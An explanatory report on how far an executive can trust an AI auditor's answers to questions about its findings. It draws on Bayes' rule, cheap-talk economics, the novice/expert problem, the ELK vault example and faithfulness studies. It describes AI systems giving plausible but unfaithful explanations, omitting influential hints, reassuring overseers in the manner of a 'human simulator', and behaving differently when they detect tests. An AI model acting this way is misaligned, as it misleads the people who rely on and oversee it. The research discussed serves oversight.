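# Why an executive might distrust an AI auditor that answers questions

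## What an AI auditor is and what questioning it is meant to achieve

An AI auditor is an artificial intelligence system that examines records, operations or another AI system and reports its findings to a person. If it runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text, that person can also ask it in ordinary language why it reached a finding and get an answer within seconds. How much these answers justify trusting the report depends partly on how language models work and partly on how people respond to explanations.

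This report uses one invented example throughout. The finance chief of a manufacturing company has an AI auditor review 400 supplier contracts overnight against the company's purchasing policy. It reports no serious problem. She cannot read 400 contracts herself, so she picks one, a three-year agreement with a warehouse that stores the company's finished goods, and asks why it passed. The auditor answers clearly and confidently that the payment terms follow company policy, a clause caps price rises at 3 per cent a year, and the limits on the supplier's liability are standard for the trade. She has heard the reasons for one verdict and must now make a decision about all 400 contracts.

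### Auditors of businesses and auditors of AI systems

Her system is close to software that companies already use. OpenAI (2025) described a contract agent that it built for its finance team when the team began handling more than a thousand contracts a month. An agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task on its own. This one takes in PDFs, scans and phone photographs of pages with handwritten edits. It retrieves the relevant passages instead of loading every page into the model, sorts the terms into a table, and flags unusual ones with a reason and a reference. Finance staff then review the result.

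Accounting firms are applying the same idea to whole audits. Auditors have always worked from samples because no one can check everything, but AB magazine, a periodical for accountants, describes AI as removing that limit. EY processes more than 1.4 trillion lines of journal entries a year and handed part of that work to agents in April 2026. KPMG (2026) announced agents that analyse every transaction in selected areas of an audit, and aims to use them in all its American private-company audits in 2027. The agents that Deloitte (2026) offers its audit staff draft preliminary conclusions and respond to staff in real time, so the findings and the answers come from the same network of agents.

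*AI asked ‘better questions’ than KPMG accountants in pilot audit of effectiveness* (The Irish Times, 2026) describes a larger trial in Britain. KPMG ran more than 100 agents over the accounts of an unnamed company in the FTSE 250, an index of mid-sized London-listed firms, while its accountants carried out the ordinary audit. Staff challenged the agents' conclusions, and in one area a person had to step in after an agent failed to match a set of regulations to the company's documents. KPMG did not rely on the trial when it signed off the accounts, and the British regulator says the human auditor stays accountable whatever technology the firm uses.

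"AI auditor" can also mean a system that examines another AI system. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, launched an open-source tool of this kind, Petri, in October 2025. According to Anthropic, a language model acting as the auditor simulates a realistic setting, sends messages to the model under test, invents the results of that model's actions and adjusts to its responses. A separate "judge" model scores the transcripts for behaviour such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute has made it a major part of how it tests whether models tend to sabotage AI research.

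The reader of a Petri report might be a manager deciding whether to release a model. Like the finance chief, she receives a verdict on more material than she could read. But unlike a contract, which stays the same while a system examines it, a model can often detect from oddities in the set-up that it is being tested. Its behaviour in the test is then a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

### How the system produces a report and then an answer

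A language model generates text one piece at a time, computing each piece from the text before it. When the model reviews the warehouse contract, the surrounding software gives it the purchasing policy and passages from the contract. The model may write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it writes the verdict.

Anthropic's *Context windows* explains that a model generates each reply from the conversation so far and the new message. When the finance chief asks "why did this contract pass?", the auditor therefore writes its answer after it has given the verdict. This answer is a self-explanation, which is a model's own account, in words, of why it gave an answer. Nothing in the process forces that account to match the computation behind the verdict. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that models lack access to the internal processes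 that generate their output, and that real introspection is therefore unlikely. They also note that the same model can give different explanations when asked the same question twice.

The model may not have its earlier reasoning text to work from. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking*, recent Claude models keep that text available throughout a conversation, while many older ones lose it when the user sends the next message. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* said that the system discards reasoning text between turns, but OpenAI has since added a setting that carries it forward on supported models. The finance chief sees at most a summary of the reasoning. On Claude models, a different model writes that summary, and no setting returns the original text.

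The article in The Irish Times quotes KPMG's head of audit in Britain as saying that the firm's system logs its agents' interactions with documents, down to individual characters and timestamps. Such a log could show whether the finance chief's system ever opened the back pages of the warehouse contract, whereas asking the system would only produce more generated text.

### What must hold before an answer justifies trust

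Sun (2026) writes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that people want explanations of a model's output so that they can decide whether and how to rely on it. The finance chief has asked about one contract and also hopes to learn something about the other 399. Her questions can justify trust in the report only if the answer is faithful, she can tell a good answer from a bad one, and she acts on the difference.

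An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the output, and plausible if it sounds reasonable to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, credits this distinction to Jacovi and Goldberg (2020). The answer that the finance chief received about the warehouse contract is faithful if the system passed the contract because it found the price cap and the other terms in order. If the system passed it because the supplier's name was on a list of approved firms, the same answer is plausible but unfaithful. Experiments have found unfaithful explanations in practice, so she has reason to consider that possibility.

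Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a model can reach a wrong verdict and still give a faithful explanation, meaning an accurate account of how it got there. The finance chief therefore also needs to judge the reasons on their merits. For this purpose, a good answer gives reasons that would support the verdict if the auditor had actually relied on them. She can judge this from the answer and the contract, but she can't determine from them whether the auditor did rely on those reasons.

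Suppose that only faithfulness fails. The warehouse contract is sound, and the finance chief knows contracts well. She looks up the clauses behind the answer and finds every reason true; if one had been false, she would have sent the whole batch back. She concludes that the system checks for price caps, and she accepts the other 399 verdicts. But the system passed the contract because its wording resembled agreements the company had approved before, and it passed a packaging contract with no price cap for the same reason. The finance chief judged the answer correctly and acted on that judgement, but her conclusion about the rest of the batch assumed a procedure that the system had not followed.

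Suppose instead that the answer is faithful but the finance chief misjudges it. The system did treat the limits on liability as standard. The contract frees the warehouse from paying for "consequential loss", a common exclusion, but a schedule at the back defines the term so broadly that it covers the destruction of the stored goods. A contracts lawyer who read "standard for the trade" would have checked the definition. The finance chief would have reopened the review if she had noticed the gap, but the phrase reassures her. An explanation's plausibility therefore depends on its reader's expertise. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical diagnosis, where technical terms may convince a layperson but a doctor would recognise flawed reasoning.

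The finance chief may also get a faithful answer, turn to the schedule, see that the liability reason is a bad one, and still let the report stand because the board meets the next morning, its papers already contain the report, and a fresh review would take a week. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists saving time and reducing workload among the pressures that shape reliance alongside trust. She can also fail to act on an answer that supports the auditor's work. The contract may be sound and the answer faithful and convincing to her, but she may still pay a law firm to read all 400 contracts again because two directors dislike the idea of software reviewing them.

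Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, use "appropriate reliance" for a person's ability to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. The finance chief also needs the system's explanations to be faithful, because she has no known answers to check its verdicts against and must judge them by those explanations. An explanation that describes a procedure that never took place can mislead even a careful reader.

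### Relying too much and relying too little

Over-reliance means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Both terms describe what a person does, regardless of how they feel. If the finance chief approves the warehouse contract with its hidden gap in liability, she over-relies, even if she feels uneasy when she signs. If the contract is sound and she refuses to renew it because she does not believe the auditor's verdict, she under-relies.

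*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) uses a slightly different standard, comparing the system with what the human would have done alone. By that standard, a person over-relies when she trusts an AI system that performs worse than she would, and under-relies when she fails to use one that performs better. The two standards can give different results. Suppose the system misses two bad contracts out of 400. Whoever signs those two has accepted wrong output, but if the company's own lawyers would have missed six, rejecting the system altogether would have been the worse decision. So an executive who finds one error in a report does not yet know whether to stop using the system.

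Automation bias, one of the tendencies that lead to over-reliance, is relying on an automated system's advice, or its lack of warnings, instead of checking for oneself. In other years, the finance chief in the contract case opened ten contracts at random before she signed. This year she opens none because the report flags nothing serious.

Algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount advice because it comes from a machine, has the opposite effect. The finance chief would have accepted the same account of the warehouse contract from her deputy, but she asks for a second opinion because software produced it. Raees and Papangelis note that people may also set advice aside because they are confident in their own ability to decide, so a refusal does not always show aversion.

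These tendencies do not always cause errors. If the system is right about nearly every contract, someone who follows it without thinking will nearly always make the right decision. Raees and Papangelis do not count that as appropriate reliance, because the person is merely complying. Her good results would end once the system was given a kind of contract it handled badly, and she would have no way to notice.

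The illusion of explanatory depth is people's belief that they understand how something works better than they do. After fifteen minutes of fluent answers from an AI auditor, a finance chief might feel ready to tell the board how it reviews a contract. Then a director asks what it does when a schedule contradicts the main text, and she finds that she has no idea. This can happen even if every answer was true, because she mistook being able to follow the answers easily for understanding the system.

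### Trusting the report, trusting the system and understanding the system

"Why did this contract pass?" is a request for understanding, but for the board, the finance chief needs a reason to trust the report. It is possible to have one without the other. Trusting the report means believing that these 400 verdicts are right. Trusting the system means expecting it to be reliable in general, including on next year's contracts. Understanding the system means knowing how it reaches its verdicts, ideally well enough to predict where it will go wrong.

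She could draw 60 of the contracts at random, have a law firm read them, and have good grounds to trust the report if the firm finds nothing wrong, all without understanding the system. She could also trust the system because it has worked well for three years, but distrust this report because half of the contracts were phone photographs with handwritten changes. Understanding the system may even lower her trust. Once she knows that it retrieves only the passages that seem relevant to each check, she has a specific reason to worry that it might have missed definitions in distant schedules, and she knows which pages to read.

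Trust and reliance also do not always match. Raees and Papangelis treat trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour. In their examples, a person may trust a system highly because it agrees with her, without assessing its advice, or may have to rely on a system that she does not trust much. A finance chief with 400 contracts, a board meeting in the morning and no lawyers to spare may well rely on the report while doubting it. Asking her how much she trusts the system would not reveal how she used its verdicts.

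## What theory says questioning can establish

The finance chief has one reassuring answer about the warehouse contract and must decide how much it should raise her confidence in the report on all 400 contracts. She can calculate this from three numbers using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

### How far one answer should move her

Suppose she starts out 90 per cent confident that the report is sound, because in past years about one review in ten missed a serious problem. If the report is sound, the auditor gives a reassuring answer 95 per cent of the time. If it is unsound, the auditor still gives one 80 per cent of the time. Her new confidence is the share of reassuring answers that come from sound reports:

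(0.90 × 0.95) ÷ (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.80) = 0.855 ÷ 0.935 ≈ 0.91

The answer has raised her confidence from 90 per cent to about 91. An auditor that never retrieved the schedule at the back of the warehouse contract will explain its verdict from the pages it did retrieve, which look fine, so the figure of 80 per cent is less harsh than it may seem.

She could instead pay a law firm to recheck the work independently. If the recheck passes 95 per cent of sound reports and 20 per cent of unsound ones, a pass raises her confidence that the report is sound to about 98 per cent.

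| Evidence | Chance of a good result if the report is sound | Chance of a good result if it is unsound | Her confidence after a good result | Her confidence after a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The auditor's answer | 95% | 80% | 91% | 69% |
| An independent recheck | 95% | 20% | 98% | 36% |

Sound reports pass both tests equally often, so the tests differ only in how often unsound reports pass. A reassuring answer is evidence that a report is sound only if sound reports produce it more often than unsound ones do. The likelihood ratio is the answer's probability if the report is sound divided by its probability if the report is unsound, and the executive multiplies her odds that the report is sound by this ratio. The ratio is about 1.2 for the auditor's answer and 4.75 for the recheck. If unsound reports produced reassuring answers as often as sound ones, the ratio would be 1, and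 she should ignore the answer however well the auditor put it.

The executive learns more from a bad answer than from a good one. If the auditor contradicts itself or cites a clause that isn't there, her confidence should drop from 90 per cent to 69. Asking is therefore worth a few minutes, even when a good answer would raise her confidence only a little.

Some questions also distinguish sound reports from unsound ones better than others. The auditor can answer "Why did this contract pass?" with a summary. If she asks "Where does the contract define consequential loss, and does the definition cover destroyed goods?", she can check the answer against the contract. If an unsound report survives that question only 40 per cent of the time, her confidence that the report is sound should rise from 90 per cent to about 96 when it does survive.

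Asking many weak questions is a poor substitute. Ten reassuring answers with a ratio of 1.2 each would raise her confidence to 98 per cent if each answer were an independent test of the auditor. But an auditor that has overlooked the schedule will probably overlook it in all ten answers, so the last nine add almost no evidence to the first.

All these figures are invented, and the finance chief can't work out the real ones from her desk. To measure them, someone has to question AI auditors about reports already known to be sound or unsound and count how often their answers are reassuring.

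### Advice from someone with a stake in the decision

The calculation took the 80 per cent as given. Economists have studied what determines such a number when the person answering cares what the listener does next. They call statements "cheap talk" if they cost nothing to make and the listener cannot verify them.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something and a receiver who acts on the sender's message in a way that affects them both. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

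In the standard worked example, the soundness of the batch is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The finance chief chooses how far to rely on the batch, on the same scale, and her loss is the square of the distance between her choice and the truth. Her adviser, for now a human, earns a bonus for quick approvals, so he wants her choice to exceed the truth by an amount b, his bias. His loss is the square of the distance between her choice and that higher point.

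Say that b is 0.1. If she took his figures at face value, he would report 0.6 when the truth was 0.5. She would learn to subtract 0.1, he would start to report 0.7, and exact figures would soon mean nothing. A vaguer statement can survive. Suppose he says only "low" or "high", with the cut between them at some point c. On hearing "low" she picks the middle of the lower range, c/2, and on hearing "high" she picks the middle of the upper range, (c + 1)/2. For the cut to hold, an adviser who sees exactly c must find the two choices equally good, so the point he favours, c + b, must lie halfway between them:

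c + b = (2c + 1)/4, which gives c = 1/2 − 2b

With b at 0.1, the cut falls at 0.3, and she chooses 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". She can believe "low" because an adviser who sees 0.2 would like her to choose 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65. The two messages reduce her average squared error from 0.083 to 0.031. Three credible messages would require a bias below 1/12. Once b reaches 1/4, the cut falls to zero and she learns nothing from what he says. In this model, she learns no more from a long and detailed account by an adviser with a bias of 0.1 than she would from the word "high". The model allows him only one message, so it does not settle how much she could learn from him in a long conversation.

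A questioner does much better if the person answering has to show evidence. Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, contrasts cheap talk with a line of work that Grossman and Milgrom each began in 1981, in which the sender can withhold information but cannot lie. If each supplier holds an inspection certificate that nobody can forge, for example, the supplier with the best result shows it. Buyers then assume that the silent suppliers are worse on average, so the second best has a reason to show its certificate too. This continues until only the worst supplier stays silent, and buyers can infer its result as well.

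The finance chief can apply the same reasoning by asking her auditor for the page and clause behind each claim and counting a missing reference against it. This works less well for omissions. She cannot tell whether the auditor left out the definition of consequential loss because it was harmless or because the auditor never retrieved it, even if every clause the auditor cites is genuine.

An AI auditor earns no bonus, and nothing about computing text requires it to have a stake in whether she approves the contracts, but training can bias its answers as a stake would. Developers commonly have people rate a model's answers, then adjust the model to make the preferred kind more likely. Astral Codex Ten's blog essay *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) gives the example of a model trained to answer truthfully about superstitions. If the people rating the answers make one mistake, their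 ratings all fit the rule "say what the questioner believes is true" but no longer all fit the rule "tell the truth".

A person rating the warehouse answer might likewise prefer "the liability limits are standard for the trade" to "I did not open the schedule that defines the main exclusion". Enough such ratings would push the auditor's answers towards reassurance, as a bonus would push the adviser's. The thresholds of 1/4 and 1/12 do not carry over, because they are derived for a receiver who knows the size of the bias and a sender who keeps adjusting to her. The finance chief does not know how far training has shifted the answers, and the shift may vary by topic. Raters who reward caution could push the answers the other way, so that the auditor raises alarms over harmless clauses. The qualitative result does apply, so the further the answers people approve of are from the true ones, the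 less weight she should give to the detail in the auditor's answers.

### How a weaker questioner can check a stronger answerer

Computer scientists have shown that someone who knows less can still sometimes test someone who knows more. For example, a colour-blind woman holds two balls that look identical to her, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. She puts both behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, brings them out and asks him whether she swapped them.

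If the balls differ in colour, he answers correctly every time. If they are the same, he has to guess, and he will be right half the time. A guesser has a 1 in 1,024 chance (1/2 to the tenth power) of getting ten rounds in a row right. In Bayes' rule, each correct answer has a likelihood ratio of 2 and all ten together have a ratio of 1,024, compared with 1.2 for the auditor's account of the warehouse contract. She now has a strong reason to believe him, even though she still cannot see colour, does not know which ball is red and does not understand how he knows.

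The test works because she knows the right answer to each question and he cannot predict it. She did the swapping, but a coin decided each swap and he could not see her hands. If she always swapped on even rounds, he could learn the pattern and pass with two red balls. Fresh coin tosses also keep the rounds independent, so ten answers provide ten times as much evidence as one on the logarithmic scale, unlike ten answers from an auditor that missed the same page each time.

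The test is an everyday version of an interactive proof, in which a verifier with modest computing power questions a prover with unlimited power. Shamir proved in 1990 that such proofs exist for every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take longer than the age of the universe. The verifier could not find the answer herself, but she can expose a false claim almost every time by asking well-chosen random questions.

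"Why did this contract pass?" is a weak test because the finance chief does not know the true reason, and the auditor can produce an acceptable one from the text of the contract and general knowledge of what such reasons sound like. She could build a better test from a contract she knows well. She makes a copy, tosses a coin to decide whether to delete the cap on price rises, submits the copy as ordinary work, and asks whether it has a cap. After ten rounds with different contracts, she should be able to tell a system that reads the clauses from one that answers based on what similar contracts usually contain.

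The executive should allow for one mistake, because real systems occasionally make them. If an auditor that reads the clauses is right 95 per cent of the time, it has a 91 per cent chance of getting at least nine out of ten right, while a guesser has about a 1 per cent chance. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of about 85, which makes it far stronger evidence than any explanation. Researchers measure AI auditors in a similar way, using faults planted in advance.

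The analogy is limited because the swap tests exactly the claim being made, "These balls differ in colour", whereas "No serious problem in 400 contracts" is not precisely defined. Catching ten deleted price caps shows only that the system notices deleted price caps. It might still miss a liability definition in a distant schedule. The results also apply to the real batch only if the system treats her altered copies as it treats everything else.

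### How a novice can judge an expert

The finance chief knows the right answer for contracts she altered herself, but for most of the batch she is like a patient listening to a doctor, a position philosophers have studied. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a novice can rationally decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. A novice here is someone who has no opinion on the subject that she is confident enough to use. Goldman listed five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, third-party appraisals of the experts (including formal credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records.

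Questioning produces arguments. Goldman separates statements that a novice can check from "esoteric" ones, whose truth she cannot judge with her own knowledge. The finance chief can check the price cap in the warehouse contract by finding the clause. The claim that a term is "standard for the trade" is esoteric to her, though not to a contracts lawyer. Expert arguments rely heavily on esoteric statements, and a novice is also poorly equipped to judge how well the evidence supports the conclusion.

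Goldman thinks arguments can help a novice indirectly. If one expert answers every objection and the other never does, the novice can reasonably infer that the first knows more, even though she cannot assess the objections herself. He considers quick, smooth replies a much weaker sign, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them too. A single AI auditor has no rival to raise objections, so the finance chief must judge it mainly by how smoothly it replies. Language models write smoothly about nearly everything, so their fluency barely differs between sound and unsound reports. Researchers have tested whether a non-expert can do better by questioning a single expert, in experiments with people as judges and AI systems as consultants.

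A Cambridge dissertation, *Experts & AI systems, explanation & trust*, applies the novice's difficulty to people who use AI. Even a complete and correct explanation may not help a listener who lacks the knowledge to see that it supports the conclusion.

The finance chief could give the same contracts to another AI system, but Goldman shows with Bayes' rule that its agreement is evidence only if it is more likely to agree with a right verdict than with a wrong one. A follower who repeats whatever his guru believes adds nothing by agreeing, because he would agree whether the guru was right or wrong. The same is true of a second system that agrees with 90 per cent of reassuring verdicts, whether they are right or wrong. The likelihood ratio is 1, and her confidence stays at 91 per cent. If the system agrees with 90 per cent of right verdicts but only 50 per cent of wrong ones, its agreement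 raises her confidence to about 95 per cent. Two systems that learned from much of the same text, or that receive the same badly scanned pages, may well share their mistakes, so she should ask where the second system could have caught an error that the first one made.

The principle behind this argument is that opinions add no weight unless they are independent. In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that this is not true in general and that Goldman's formal proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. The principle does look too strong if it covers every kind of dependence. For example, a junior lawyer who adopts a colleague's view only after years of seeing that colleague proved right adds some evidence about the colleague. The objection does not undermine the calculation for the two AI systems, because that calculation starts from how often the second system agrees with wrong verdicts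 and makes no general claim about dependence.

Goldman illustrates bias with a study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations, 38 per cent reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. To check the auditor for bias, the finance chief can ask who built it, who chose it and who looks bad if it finds a problem. This is often easier to learn than anything about the quality of the analysis.

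Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of all. He points out that a novice can sometimes check an expert's past answers even if she couldn't judge them when they were given, because a statement that only experts can assess at one time can become obvious later. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there on the day can see whether it happens. Some faults in a contract also become obvious with time. If the warehouse burns down and the company cannot recover the value of its goods, the finance chief will know without a law degree that the auditor's verdict was wrong.

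Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that the five criteria fail exactly when a novice needs them. Applying them well takes expertise, because she has to know whether the experts' agreement is suitably independent, which third parties to believe and whose interests distort more. Philosophers call it "epistemic trespassing" when experts pass judgement outside their own field, and Levy thinks that a novice who applies the criteria to an ongoing dispute does something similar and at least as unreliable. He also doubts track records. New brake pads that work well show that a mechanic can fit them, but not that the old ones needed replacing.

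That example fits the contract auditor closely. A fire exposes a gap that the auditor missed. But if the auditor flags a clause and the company renegotiates it, nobody finds out whether the original clause would have done harm, so false alarms are hardly ever discovered. Past results also apply only to the system as it was at the time. If the supplier replaces the underlying model, the company in effect has a new auditor that those results don't cover.

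Levy has in mind persistent public disputes, such as the one over climate change, in which well-funded groups try to make the evidence hard to interpret. The finance chief's position is easier because she has a law firm whose work she knows, and Levy accepts that people can use the criteria to extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones. The firm can read a random sample of the 400 contracts to give her the track record she lacks. Levy's objection applies more strongly to her interview with the auditor, since she can judge the esoteric parts of an answer only if she already knows the subject.

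Another objection is that AI systems are not experts. *Experts or Authorities?* argues that they lack the relation to understanding that expertise requires, and that trust should instead go to the combination of a person and a system she has learned to use well. A tested record of correct verdicts is useful whether or not the system understands anything, so the objection matters more when the finance chief generalises from one answer to the next. A lawyer who explains a liability clause well probably handles indemnities well too, because both draw on the same grasp of contract law. One good answer from a language model is much weaker evidence that it will handle the next clause well.

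### When honest and pleasing answers look the same

Goldman and Levy both write about human experts, who usually know why they believe what they say. An AI system raises a further problem, because it may contain information that would change the user's mind but never appears in its answers. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, which works on the safety of advanced AI, sets out this problem using an imaginary vault.

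An AI system runs a vault's machinery to protect a diamond. It predicts what the security camera will show after each possible series of actions and carries out the series whose predicted video people rate best. Some series are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the lens, and the video would look perfect. But to predict that video correctly, the system must in some form have computed that the picture would be there. The natural remedy is to train an additional part of the system, the reporter, to use those computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

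People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases. Christiano and colleagues call one the direct translator, which converts what the system has computed into human terms. The other is the human simulator, which answers with what a person would believe after watching the video. Asked whether the diamond is still there, both answer yes if it plainly is and no if a thief plainly carries it off. If the theft is invisible on camera, the translator answers no but the simulator answers yes. Nobody can score that case correctly in training, because the people scoring it believe the diamond is safe. If they ever mark a case wrongly, the error favours the simulator, which reproduces their mistake.

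Suppose reviewers trained the contract auditor on short agreements they had read in full. On those agreements, an auditor that reports what it found gives the same answers as one that reports what a reviewer would believe. The warehouse contract is many pages long, and the harmful definition is at the back. If the system has processed that definition, the first kind of auditor mentions that the exclusion covers destroyed goods, while the second calls the limits standard, because a reviewer who had read only the main text would think so. The finance chief cannot tell which kind she has by asking about clauses she can check, because both kinds give the same answers about those.

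The two-ball test suggests using questions that the trainer can answer correctly but an ordinary observer would get wrong. In one strategy from the report, a skilled operator runs the vault herself and sometimes fakes the video well enough to fool other people. She knows the truth, so when a reporter imitates the fooled observers, she marks its answers wrong. Christiano and colleagues reply, as Astral Codex Ten recounts it, that the reporter might instead learn to imitate the operator. It would then expose every trick she could think of, but no others. Deleting price caps to train or test an auditor has the same weakness, because it covers only faults that someone in the company could imagine.

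In 2022 the Alignment Research Center held a contest for better ideas. Its *ELK prize results* reports that it received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, including 32 prizes of between $5,000 and $20,000, and describes a counterexample to each of the main families of proposal.

Some entrants wanted to reward reporters whose answers vary with what is really happening, since the simulator gives the same answer whenever the video is the same. But a reporter could vary its answers by picking at random among the stories that fit the video. Another entrant suggested that training could penalise answers that flip suddenly between similar cases. If a thief puts up a false screen faster in each of a series of thefts, the camera eventually fails to catch it, and the simulator's answer flips at that point although the thefts hardly differ. The counterexample is a system that stores its picture of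 the world as sentences, where inserting the word "not" barely changes what is stored but greatly changes the world it describes.

Favouring simplicity in training seems more promising, but it fails if the system's internal description is too remote from human concepts. The system has already worked out where the diamond is, so translating that result should take less computation than imitating a whole human mind. But if the system tracks individual atoms, finding "the diamond" among them may be harder than predicting what a person would say. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, identifies translating between an AI system's model of the world and a human one as the core difficulty. A contract auditor might similarly rely on a statistical resemblance to past agreements that has no name in contract law, and "the terms are standard" would then be easier to produce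 than an accurate description.

Astral Codex Ten explains one more strategy with the example of an employer who suspects her Chinese interpreter of making things up. She secretly plays him a recording in Japanese. An honest interpreter says he can't understand it, while a fraud "translates" it fluently. The equivalent for AI is to alter the system's inner workings and see whether the reporter's answers break down. A fraud could pass the test by checking that the speech is Chinese before inventing a translation, and the Alignment Research Center gives the same kind of counterexample for AI. The finance chief could still try a simple version. In a new session, she gives the auditor a contract and asks why it reached a verdict that it never actually reached. If it gives reasons as readily as it did for the warehouse, its fluency is no evidence about the real verdicts.

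All these counterexamples describe systems that could exist, but nobody has shown that today's auditors work this way. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* acknowledges that such situations may or may not come up in practice. The organisation wants methods that work even in the worst case, so it rejects any method that would fail on even one system it can coherently describe. An executive choosing software, by contrast, can reasonably use a method that usually works, provided that someone has measured how often it does.

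Some evidence from real models is encouraging. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes models that researchers trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple statistical detectors that read the models' internal activity, especially in the middle layers, could usually recover the correct answer while the model was writing the wrong one. As in the vault, the output misrepresented information that was present, but here the researchers could recover that information without relying on the model's words.

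Anthropic has also trained models to describe their own learned behaviour. Its researchers gave each of many copies of a model a known habit, such as playing down fire risks, then trained a shared add-on to make each copy state its habit when asked. Because the researchers had implanted the habits, they could reward accurate answers, whereas ordinary raters could reward only answers that seemed plausible. Christiano and colleagues' doubt about the skilled operator applies here too, because an add-on trained on implanted habits may not describe a habit that arose without anyone's knowledge.

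## Tests of whether models' explanations match how they reached their answers

The finance chief can't tell from the warehouse answer whether the auditor passed the contract because of its terms or because the supplier was on a list of approved firms. A researcher could find out by taking the supplier off the list and rerunning the review. If the verdict changes, the list mattered, and a faithful explanation has to mention it. Most tests of faithfulness are versions of this experiment.

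### Changing one thing in the input

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the method with a question about Jordan, who stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report. Asked whether Jordan's motive was to be helpful or to take credit, the model picks "to be helpful" and explains that staying late is generous. The researchers then insert one word, so that Jordan *secretly* stayed late, and ask again.

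Suppose the model now picks "to take credit". The inserted word is the only change to the question, so it caused the switch. A faithful explanation would mention that the secrecy suggests a hidden motive. An explanation that still describes a generous colleague does not account for the answer.

One pair of questions is weak evidence, because a model's explanation may include the inserted word by chance or habit. Researchers therefore run many pairs and sort them into four groups.

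| | The explanation mentions the change | The explanation does not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| The change altered the answer | Faithful | Unfaithful, because it omits a real cause |
| The change did not alter the answer | Unfaithful, because it names a false cause | Faithful |

Some tests count only the top row, which would give full marks to a model that mentioned everything. Cheah and colleagues use a measure that covers all four groups, the correlation between influence and mention. Say that researchers add the supplier to the approved list in 100 contract reviews and the verdict changes in 50 of them. The explanations mention the list in 30 of those 50 reviews and in 10 of the other 50. The correlation is:

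(30 × 40 − 20 × 10) ÷ √(50 × 50 × 40 × 60) ≈ 0.41

A perfectly faithful auditor would score 1, while one that always or never mentioned the approved list would score 0. The score covers only that list, so a researcher who didn't think to vary the contract's length would not learn whether length had influenced the verdicts.

### How often models mention a hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test for chains of thought in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they reordered the options in the worked examples at the top of a prompt so that the right answer was always (A). Models then chose (A) more often on new questions, and their reasoning supported that answer without mentioning the pattern.

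*Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a 2025 Anthropic paper, applied the test to models that reason at length before answering. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option, and examined the cases in which the hint changed the answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of those cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent.

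*Lie to Me* (2026), a larger and more recent test, found higher but widely varying rates. It covers 12 reasoning models and 10,276 answers that a hint had influenced. The chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of those answers, and rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, nearly twice its rate in Anthropic's test, so the results evidently depend heavily on the choice of hints and the scoring method. A second scoring method in the same study raised one model's rate from 84.9 to 94.7 per cent and lowered another's from 81.0 to 71.9.

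Both studies examined reasoning that the model wrote before its answer, whereas the finance chief asks for reasons afterwards. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) tested that situation more directly. It added one sentence before each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions, saying that a domain expert had reached a particular answer, which was always wrong. It also asked each question without the sentence, because models picked that wrong option about 22 per cent of the time anyway.

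In three small open models, a sentence giving an expert's choice of option raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. The models then explained their choices in a separate turn. Three of the four models tested attributed the answer to the expert in at most 1.8 per cent of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4 per cent.

These models are much smaller than leading commercial ones, so their rates do not apply to the finance chief's auditor, but the set-up resembles her interview. For example, the file on the warehouse contract might contain an email from the head of procurement saying that the lawyers have already approved the contract. The email could determine the verdict even if the auditor's answer listed only the payment terms, the price cap and the liability limits.

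She could instead ask her software supplier for the chain of thought, since the rates are higher for reasoning written before the answer. But the chain of thought may become less useful. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the chain of thought of its GPT-6 Astra model is harder to monitor.

Hint tests are also becoming less informative about the strongest models, which follow planted hints less often. If a hint never changes the answer, testers can't check whether the explanation would have mentioned it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "vanishing signal problem" and cites the documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Anthropic acknowledged that it had no viable test dedicated to the faithfulness of reasoning.

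### What an omission leaves open

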